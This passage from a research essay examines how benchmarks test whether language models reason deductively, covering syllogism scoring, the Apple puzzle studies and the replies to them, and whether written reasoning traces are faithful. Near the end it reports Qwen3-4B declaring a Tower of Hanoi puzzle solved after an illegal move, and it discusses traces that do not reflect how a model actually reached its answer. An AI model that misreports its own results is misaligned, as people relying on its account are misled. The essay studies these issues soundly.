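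*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a small language model to translate each sentence into logical notation, then passes the result to a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. The system disagreed with the answer key on 21 of 500 practice items, and the key was wrong on ten of them. For example, if every bird is an animal and every animal is flightless, it follows that no birds can fly, but the key marked an argument of this kind as invalid. A model that agreed with the key on those ten items would have gained credit for logical mistakes.

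In another nine cases, the answer depended on how one interpreted the sentences. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" can mean that some flowers are not plants or that none are. If roses are flowers, only the second reading implies that some roses are not plants. Kartáč and colleagues counted only two of the 21 disagreements as clear errors by their system.

Even when a program labels the answers, the test's designers must choose a logic. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) discusses this problem for "if". Textbook logic treats "if P then Q" as a material conditional, which is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in all other cases. On this reading, "No student will fail if she studies hard" means that "if she studies hard, she will fail" is false of every student. This implies that every student studies hard, which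 nobody would conclude from the sentence. Holliday and colleagues report that philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally reject this account of the everyday "if", although many tests of people and of language models still assume it.

On the textbook account, it is also valid to swap the two parts of a conditional and negate both. From "if it's raining, then it's not raining hard", one could infer that if it's raining hard, it's not raining. A model that did not draw this conclusion would lose a mark on a test based on that account. Holliday and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving disputed patterns out of their main score.

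A 2024 study tested 29 models on 20 examples of each inference pattern, with further versions that used nonsense words ("If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled") or put the premises in a different order. A model's answers to the ordinary and nonsense versions were strongly correlated (0.85), which suggested that 20 examples were enough to show how it treated the form of an argument. Every model made some basic mistakes with conditionals or with words such as "might" and "must", though the best models now rarely fail on the simple patterns.

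### Why 94% can be worthless

Each of the three statements in a syllogism can be one of four types, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The term that the two premises share can be the subject or the predicate of each, which gives four arrangements and 64 × 4 = 256 forms. Of these, 24 are valid on the traditional reading (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*) and 15 on the modern one.

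The nine forms that the modern reading rejects are valid only if we assume that the things under discussion exist. They all draw a "some" conclusion from two premises that begin with "all" or "no", as in "All unicorns are animals, and all unicorns have horns, so some animals have horns." Kartáč and colleagues used a theorem prover that followed the modern reading, while the competition followed the traditional one, so they automatically added the missing "some" statements to make the two agree.

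On a test with one item for each of the 256 syllogistic forms, a model that answers "invalid" regardless of the item is right on 232 items (90.6%) by the traditional answer key and 241 (94.1%) by the modern one.

Accuracy on such a test also hides differences between better models. Suppose that, by the traditional key, a strict model rejects all 232 invalid forms but accepts only 12 of the 24 valid ones, while a generous model accepts all 24 valid forms and also 12 invalid ones. Both get 244 out of 256, or 95.3%. To tell them apart, one can average a model's accuracy on valid forms with its accuracy on invalid forms:

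balanced accuracy = (accuracy on valid items + accuracy on invalid items) / 2

The strict model then gets (50 + 100)/2 = 75%, the generous model gets (100 + 94.8)/2 = 97.4%, and the model that always answers "invalid" gets 50%. Designers can get much the same result by making half of the items valid.

Even on a balanced test, a system can store the right verdict for every syllogistic form, because there are so few forms. Two teams in the SemEval competition did this deliberately. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, describe a system that identifies the form of each syllogism and looks it up in a table of the 24 valid ones. It got a perfect score on the English validity task. Muhamad and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form and let a program do the rest, which raised accuracy from the model's own 98.43% to 100%. A system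 can therefore get a perfect score on syllogisms with a table of 24 entries and a good ability to paraphrase. That may count as reasoning for someone who defines reasoning as content-independent computation, but the score doesn't show that the system could handle an argument with seven premises.

### Separating validity from believability

If every valid argument on a test has a believable conclusion, a model can pass by judging the conclusion alone. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) guarded against this in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*. They took 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each, one with invented words, one with the premises swapped and one with both changes. They labelled all 160 items for validity and, separately, for believability. For example, the argument "Everything with an engine needs oil, and cars need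 oil, so cars have engines" is invalid, but its conclusion is believable.

Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 99.6% accuracy. It gave the same answer to all four versions of a syllogism 99.0% of the time, so it can hardly have relied on particular words or on the order of the premises. Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B did worst, with 51.9%. Always answering "invalid" would have scored 52.5%, because 84 of the 160 items are invalid.

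To measure the influence of believability, Poddar and colleagues subtracted each model's accuracy on items where validity and believability conflict from its accuracy on items where they agree. Twelve models did better when the two agreed, and the average difference was 10.8 percentage points. This may not show that the models judged arguments by their conclusions, as people often do, because the researchers counted conclusions with invented words as unbelievable, which made the test lopsided. Their totals imply the following numbers of items:

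| | Believable | Unbelievable or invented |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

A model that always answers "invalid" is right on 64 of the 82 items where the labels agree (78.0%) and on 20 of the 78 where they conflict (25.6%). It would therefore show a belief bias of 52.4 points, more than any of the 14 models, while ignoring the content of the items. A habit of answering "invalid" fits the results rather well. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest measured bias at 46.9 points, accepted only 16.2% of the valid arguments. The two models with a negative bias accepted most of the valid arguments but also many of the invalid ones. Believability may also have swayed some of the models, but this measure can't separate its effect from that of a habit of answering "invalid".

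Poddar and colleagues also marked the same answers as if they were judgements of plausibility, although they had not asked the models for these. A perfect logician would score 82 out of 160, or 51.3%, on this second marking, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 51.7%. The models' average was 56.2%, from which Poddar and colleagues concluded that models struggle to judge plausibility.

### A penalty for mistakes made by chance

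The SemEval organizers went further and built the influence of content into the ranking. Let VP be a system's percentage accuracy on valid, plausible items, VI on valid, implausible items, NP on invalid, plausible items and NI on invalid, implausible items. The content effect is

CE = (|VP − VI| + |NP − NI| + |VP − NP| + |VI − NI|) / 4

and the combined score is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A system with perfect accuracy has a content effect of 0 and a combined score of 100.

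The last two terms of the content effect compare valid items with invalid ones, so a preference for one answer can increase them. If a system always answers "invalid", VP and VI are 0 and NP and NI are 100. Its content effect is then 50, which would suggest a strong content bias even though the system ignored the content.

There is also a problem with chance. The English test had only 191 items, or about 48 in each group, so a few random mistakes make the four accuracies differ. Kartáč and colleagues worked out how large a content effect to expect from a system that is equally accurate on all four groups and makes its mistakes at random. If a is its accuracy, as a fraction, and N is the number of items in each group, the answer is approximately

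200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

The formula is the product of three factors. The measured accuracy of one group has a standard deviation of 100 × √(a(1 − a)/N) percentage points. The difference between two such groups has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and the average size of a normally distributed difference, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation.

An unbiased system that is 98% accurate has an expected content effect of about 2.3, which reduces its combined score to about 45. In the test by Muhamad and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash working alone had an accuracy of 98.43%, a content effect of 2.13 and a combined score of 45.74. Muhamad and colleagues attribute two of its mistakes to plausible conclusions. They may be right, but an unbiased system that made equally few mistakes would probably have scored much the same. Kartáč and colleagues simulated many such systems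 and found that only four entries in the English validity task had a content effect too large to attribute to chance.

### Rules that a model cannot have seen

It is difficult to hold back rules from today's models, because they have learned from textbooks that cover every standard rule of logic. The alternative is to invent rules, as Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did for grammar and vocabulary in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. (A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together based on how often they occur together, without regard to meaning.) They described made-up languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, a base model from the Llama family and a Qwen model, which they ran with and without a reasoning trace. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and the prompts contained no examples of correct output to copy. Following the instructions often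 meant writing something that would be unlikely in ordinary text.

Zimmerman and colleagues collected 50 outputs from each model for each rule. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations into the invented languages matched the answer key exactly. These results are hard to explain if models only reproduce familiar sequences of words, because familiar sequences would often have been wrong. The researchers claim only that the models formed abstractions from the meaning of the instructions, and explicitly do not claim that this amounts to reasoning. Applying a stated rule to a new case is part of deduction, but their tasks did not require a model to judge whether one statement follows from others.

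### Does the test measure reasoning?

A test can be free of shortcuts and still measure something other than what its name suggests. In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. This is unrelated to the validity of arguments. The second marking in the study by Poddar and colleagues had low construct validity because it used answers about logic to measure judgements about plausibility.

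For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, of which 18.5% targeted reasoning. Across all 445, 78.2% defined what they were supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. When nobody agrees on a definition of an ability, the reviewers recommend saying what does not count as that ability. For example, a designer could state that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning. This advice is useful for tests of deduction because it requires designers to name the rival explanations that the test is supposed to exclude.

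The philosopher Timo Freiesleben recommends a more theoretical approach in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), which compares three accounts of what it takes to measure an ability. On the causal account, a reasoning test is valid only if the ability exists in the system and differences in it cause differences in scores. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether there is enough evidence for the particular conclusions people draw from a score. On the nomological account, which goes back to a 1955 proposal by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, an ability is defined by its place in a network of relations to other abilities and tasks.

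Freiesleben prefers the nomological account. The causal account is hard to apply because researchers have so far found mechanisms inside language models mostly for narrow behaviours, and the inferential account does little to explain what reasoning is. On the nomological account, researchers should draw up the network of related tasks and abilities before they write any test items. Freiesleben would start from a well-established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing number sequences, judging syllogisms and planning, and is associated with abilities such as working memory. A model that did well only on syllogisms, one narrow task among several, would therefore not qualify as a good reasoner. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one.

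A network of correlations between test scores would be better evidence than a score on a benchmark named "reasoning", but it can't exclude every rival explanation. Holliday and colleagues found that models with higher scores on conditionals also tended to score higher on general knowledge and school mathematics. We would expect this if a single ability were behind all three, but also if larger models did better at everything.

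Psychologists have statistical methods for estimating a few underlying abilities from many test scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that when researchers apply these methods to language models, the resulting "abilities" are often little more than a measure of each model's size. Kearns proposes a method that treats size as a separate influence on abilities, which in turn influence scores. On results from a public leaderboard, this method predicted performance on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than an existing method based on how scores grow with size. It can better estimate what a group of tests have in common, but whether that common factor counts as reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined.

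### What answers alone cannot settle

Poddar and colleagues describe two ways to check a syllogism. One is to translate it into logical notation and test whether the conclusion follows. The other is to go through all 256 forms once, list the valid ones, and consult the list from then on. Both methods give the same answer for every form, whatever the syllogism is about, so no collection of syllogisms can show which method a model uses. The list alone would not cover longer arguments, but a model could break them into syllogisms and look up each one. If a definition of reasoning includes one method and excludes the other, deciding whether a model reasons requires evidence besides its answers.

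It can also be unclear which part of a system is responsible for its correct answers. In the experiments by Kartáč and colleagues, a small Qwen model was right on 84.17% of the practice items when it judged them directly and on 95.83% when it only translated them for the theorem prover. When it was given the translations and had to do the prover's job, it was right on only 79.22%. Someone who saw only the 95.83% might have concluded that the model was good at logic, when it was mainly good at translation. The researchers knew what each part did because they had put the system together themselves, but nobody has a comparable plan of the inside of a language model.

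Judging a model only by its answers can also make it look worse at deduction than it is. On five-step PrOntoQA problems with invented words, InstructGPT did no better than guessing when the rules came in the harder order. But Saparov and He also had a program check the steps it wrote, and 93.2% of its steps across the five-step problems with invented words followed correctly by modus ponens. When several rules applied, InstructGPT often picked one that didn't help answer the question, and it seldom returned to a useful line of reasoning.

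## What mistakes show about whether a model reasons

As InstructGPT's valid steps on PrOntoQA show, a low score can mislead as much as a high one. Sceptics still often argue from mistakes, and the argument from failure usually has this form:

1. If a model reasons, it does not make this mistake.
2. The model makes this mistake.
3. Therefore, the model does not reason.

This argument is valid by modus tollens, so its conclusion depends on whether the first premise is true. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* comes close to making this argument when it claims that even the latest reasoning models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably", meaning on problems unlike their training data. The word "reliably" makes this claim weaker than the title, because a model can reason without doing so reliably.

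### People make such mistakes too

People's judgments of whether an argument is valid depend partly on its content. In 1983, the psychologists Evans, Barston and Pollard found that people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) recount in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. In one of the 2022 paper's own examples, the premises are that every student reads and that some readers write essays, and the conclusion is that some students write essays. Many people call this argument valid. Far fewer accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors, though both arguments are invalid.

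Wason's selection task, from 1968, shows that people also struggle with conditionals. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break it. Most people pick D, but they pick 3 much more often than 7, as if the rule also meant that every 3 has a D behind it. Even academic mathematicians chose correctly less than half the time. People do much better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many then check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, which is logically the same choice. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter a content effect.

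Some mistakes occur even when the subject matter does not encourage them. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) used data from 139 people who chose conclusions for pairs of premises about unrelated groups, such as hunters and swimmers. When a valid conclusion existed, people chose a correct one about half the time. Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most concluded that no artists are chemists. Only 3% of answers were the correct one, that some chemists are not artists (the bakers, assuming there are some).

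A failure on Wason's selection task is weak evidence that a system does not reason. If test-takers must turn exactly two of the four cards, only one of the six possible pairs is right, so a system that picks at random fails five times in six. Suppose a system that reasons fails half the time, which is a little better than the mathematicians did. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 0.5 / 0.83 = 0.6, so by Bayes' theorem a failure lowers a 20% probability that the system reasons only to about 13%.

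### Content effects in language models

Lampinen and colleagues gave newly written problems to people and to models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. On easy items, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", both people and models did well, and the subject matter made little difference. On syllogisms, people and all the models were more accurate when a conclusion's validity matched its believability, mainly because they tended to accept any believable conclusion. On Wason's task, people and three of the five models did clearly better with realistic rules, and the models generally did better than the people.

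Eisape and colleagues tested four sizes of PaLM 2 on syllogisms. The best was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for people, and the syllogisms that were hard for the models were also hard for people. The models shared people's three most marked fallacies and, like people, were influenced by the order in which the premises named the groups. They almost never answered "nothing follows", though that was correct for 37 of the 64 pairs of premises. These were base models, so it is doubtful that they were trying to answer correctly.

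Newer measurements are mixed. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work that found content effects with rules of logic other than syllogisms. But in the December 2025 tests by Poddar and colleagues, the best models were less than two percentage points more accurate when validity and believability agreed, and more accurate models generally had smaller gaps. Their measure is also affected by a tendency to answer "invalid", but a model that gets nearly everything right cannot have a large gap from either cause. Lampinen and colleagues found content effects mainly on harder tasks, so short syllogisms may now be too easy to reveal them in the best models.

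### What a shared mistake shows

A model that had only absorbed the patterns of human text would make human-like errors, because people's faulty inferences are in the text. Eisape and colleagues explain the biases they found this way. If absorbed patterns and human-like reasoning predict the errors about equally well, the errors are hardly evidence for either. They do weaken the argument that a model's mistakes show it does not reason, since people who can reason commonly make the same mistakes.

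Cases where models and people differ are more informative. When told that some bakers are artists and no bakers are chemists, people did barely better than chance at finding a conclusion, while the larger PaLM 2 models did much better. A model that only reproduced people's usual answers would have made the same errors. But training text also includes logic textbooks, so the models may have imitated those instead.

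Content effects are evidence against the claim that a model always applies the same procedure whatever the subject. But the model may still have such a procedure, which something else sometimes overrides. Anyone who thinks a person can know how to judge syllogisms and still be misled by a believable conclusion already makes this distinction between competence and performance.

### Two ways to be unfair to a model

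Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use this distinction almost only to discount language models' successes, and take the models' failures at face value. Guest and Martin had complained that researchers in neuroscience do the opposite and excuse a network's failures. Both complaints can be right, because both object to treating evidence selectively.

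The first bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe is auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested. Something else may have caused the failure. The test may demand an additional skill. Models often did worse when researchers asked them which of two sentences was better English than when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". A model may also have too little computation available, like a student who fails a problem in their head but solves it on paper. Or one process inside a network may interfere with another. Small networks trained on a kind of arithmetic have learned a general method and still made errors because memorized answers interfered with it.

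The danger is that any mistake can be excused by blaming some demand of the task other than reasoning. In one dispute, models did well on letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) but worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without running code. Millière and Rathkopf would call a demand auxiliary only if the failure comes from parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. In practice, the best check is to remove the demand and see whether the model succeeds.

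The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's method because it differs from ours. A model that learned a general way of adding numbers that no person uses would still be adding, but a giant table of memorized sums would not, because it would fail on new ones. Human thought may be the only undisputed example we have, which makes it a reasonable place to start looking, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that it should not be a requirement. A mistake that no person would make is evidence that a model works differently from people, but whether it is also evidence against reasoning depends on what caused it.

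### Apple's puzzles

The best-known argument from failure is based on *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple released in June 2025. They used puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
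- In Checker Jumping, rows of red and blue checkers change places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. The models made 25 attempts at each size, and a program checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to near zero. The reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, then shrank near the point of collapse, although the models had room to write more.

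Two further findings seemed worse. Models given the exact procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping still failed at about the same sizes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models do not develop reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity.

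### The replies

Lawsen (2025) responded within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also argued that long Hanoi solutions exceed the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, more than the 64,000 allowed. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a firm result.

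The point about River Crossing is clearly right, and the revised version of the Apple study drops those items, along with Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The point about length explains much less, because the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models chose to stop early, and some did write that they were stopping to keep the answer short. But a solution that stops early is still correct up to the point where it stops, and with eight disks the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40 of 255.

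The programs are weak evidence too. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could write the program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use tools, comparing this to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The objection is fair if the aim is to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that length could not be the obstacle, but the model still ran into trouble at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, because they made legal moves back and forth without progress. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but that version is easy despite its length,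 since one can ferry two pairs over, send one back and repeat. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

### Small slips in long tasks

A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly as problems get longer even if it still follows the right method. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes L moves without error with probability p^L. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles L, which roughly squares that probability.

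| Disks | Moves | Success if 1 move in 1,000 goes wrong | Success if 1 move in 100 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |

The last column looks like a collapse, though the slip rate is the same in every row. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) take abrupt failure as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect a genuine reasoner to get worse gradually. But they also give this formula and observe that it leads to sharp collapse, so a sharp drop can't show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

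Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that independent slips do not fit the data well. They propose that small errors in how a network attends to earlier text build up with the length of the task, and that the output goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy is

1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

where c is the length of the task and r measures the noise. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. They tested the general formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted most of the eight tasks well. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, so this supports their explanation without excluding others.

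One of Raju and Netrapalli's tasks was the Tower of Hanoi with the procedure supplied, and accuracy collapsed there too. They conclude that the failure was not one of reasoning, because the procedure left nothing to reason out. Shojaee and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of result, that the models cannot follow logical steps. The disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means. If it means search, as Nwadike and colleagues define it, carrying out a fixed procedure is not reasoning, and failing at it is little evidence about whether a model reasons. If it means applying rules correctly however many times they are needed, the failure is evidence against reasoning, though Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably class isolated slips as errors of performance.

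Engineers can also get around the slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built around language models that completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, over a million moves, without a mistake. The whole system's success does not show that a model could do the same on its own.

### Whether newer models still fail

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong" and due to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Nobody appears to have published a retest on these models, so the claim rests on his word. If it is true, the collapse Apple reported is no evidence about current models and was a poor guide to what this kind of system can do.

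Other recent models still collapse on some tests. Utsho and colleagues ran six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro did best at finding true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, but failed a Hanoi level that Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. The study counted unreadable or unfinished answers as failures, so some of these results may reflect formatting. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two leading models solved about 1% of very long symbolic problems on their own and 88% when they could run code. GPT-5.5 itself did much worse on the longest deductions set by Al-Negheimish and colleagues than on their shortest. That task differs from Apple's, so the result does not contradict Bubeck, but it shows that length still mattered.

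### The failures that count most

A failure is strong evidence against reasoning when a reasoner would seldom make it and a rival explanation predicts it. The clearest cases are errors predictable from a shortcut. BERT made errors when the number of rules in a problem no longer correlated with the answer, and several models answered "switch" to a version of the Monty Hall problem altered to make that answer wrong. A reasoner's careless mistakes would not match the shortcut's predictions like this. Such errors can occur even on short problems, so accumulated slips cannot explain them.

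Erratic failures also matter, because they are evidence that a model isn't using a single general procedure. Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition but worked once they made the model follow one specified procedure. They suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first wrong Hanoi move before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. If its error rate per move were constant, the first error would come at about the same place in both. But people also change methods with the size of a problem, as when they add small numbers in their heads and large ones on paper.

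The comparison between River Crossing and the Tower of Hanoi is weaker evidence against reasoning than it first appears, because a solver that reasons might also find 11 moves of River Crossing harder than 31 moves of Hanoi. Hanoi has a simple recipe for every move, while River Crossing requires looking ahead. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them, which would fit Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval.

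How a model continues after a mistake can matter more than the mistake. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without a reasoning trace, on a seven-disk Hanoi puzzle. Its first 22 moves were correct, but at move 23 it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It listed 40 more moves and wrote at move 63 that every disk had reached the last peg, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. The illegal move could be a slip, but the false claim that the puzzle was solved is harder to explain that way, because a solver that kept track of the disks would have found most of them still in the wrong place.

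## Whether a model's written steps show how it reached its answer

Qwen3-4B's output stated that it had solved the seven-disk puzzle, and we know this was false only because the output included the moves. Written steps seem to give direct evidence of how a model reached its answer, which a bare answer lacks, but they can support three different claims. The first is that the steps are valid, meaning each follows from the problem or from earlier steps. The second is that the answer depends on the steps, so changing them would change the answer. The third is that the steps describe the computation that produced the answer, in which case researchers call the trace faithful.

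None of these guarantees the others. In the PrOntoQA problem about Alex the wumpus, without the distracting sentence, a model could answer "false" by the shortcut of looking for "not", and then write a valid chain of steps from wumpus to tumpus to dumpus. The answer would not depend on those steps, and they would not describe how the model got it.

### Traces borrowed from other problems

The traces of large models can run to dozens of pages of ordinary language, which makes them hard to check. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod, Kambhampati and colleagues avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled from the start and the estimated distance left to the goal. The trace lists the cells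 as A* considers them, so a program can check every entry.

One model learned from 500,000 mazes with their solutions and no traces. Another also saw the correct traces. A third saw each maze paired with a trace from a different maze. The researchers then trained the last two models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths.

| Traces in the training data | Mazes solved | Mazes solved after reinforcement learning | Solved mazes with a fully valid trace, before and after |
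|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Correct | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.7%, 98.2% |
| From other mazes | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0%, 0% |

Traces about the wrong maze improved accuracy as much as traces about the right one. So if a model answers more accurately when it writes a trace, that does not prove that the written steps contribute to the answer in the way they appear to. On another type of maze, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model with correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

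A single wrong entry invalidates a trace that may be thousands of tokens long, so 97.7% is a high rate. The researchers swapped traces only in the training data, so the experiment leaves open whether the models' answers depended on the text they had just written. It does show that this text can help without being a valid argument. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from further training Qwen3 8B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

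### Dots in place of steps

An earlier experiment at New York University replaced the written steps with a row of dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small network to say whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. With twelve numbers in the list, a model that answered at once was right 66% of the time, close to chance, while a model that first produced the dots was right every time. The dots carry no information, but the network computes something at each one and can use the results later.

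The network had to learn this from examples that included real written steps, and those steps had to be ones it could carry out in parallel. Training on steps that built on one another almost never worked. The commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots, but some newer models do. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) set problems such as "If ab is 51 and da is 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" (The answer is 164.) Without special training, dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. A Qwen model of similar size gained little on some tasks and nothing on others. A large model can evidently carry out several steps that do not appear in its text.

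### What a network cannot do in one pass

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, explains why dots cannot replace every kind of step. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can take only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass, so theorists compare it to a circuit whose depth stays the same however long the input is. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that, under some standard conjectures, transformers cannot solve certain problems outside this class without intermediate steps.

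One of these problems is whether a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction. Many tests of deduction use such rules, including the one Zhang and colleagues gave BERT ("anyone smart and cautious is sad"). Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers can solve the problem if they can write enough intermediate tokens, because each token can record a result for later passes to build on. Dots let the network do more computation in parallel, but they record no results, and Pfau and colleagues point out that a model using them still cannot solve problems outside TC⁰.

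Such theorems are about what happens as problems grow without limit, and they may say little about problems of realistic size. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem that needs no unproved conjecture. It says that a network with L layers cannot perform L look-ups in a row, each depending on the last, if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per value and n is the length of the prompt. Take a network with two layers, 12 heads of size 64 and 16-bit values. The left side is 12,288 and the exponent on the right is 1/256, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 12,288²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10¹⁰⁴⁷. This also explains why the maze results do not contradict the theory. Those mazes all had the same modest size, and the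 models wrote out their paths one move at a time, which gave them some sequential steps anyway.

Experiments therefore have to show whether steps matter at ordinary sizes. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could track an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after each rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the finished steps with filler, the same models were right about one time in 60, the rate expected from guessing. Filler also reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy on four rotations described in words from 62% to at most 3%. On sets of competition mathematics problems, it lowered the accuracy of four downloadable reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

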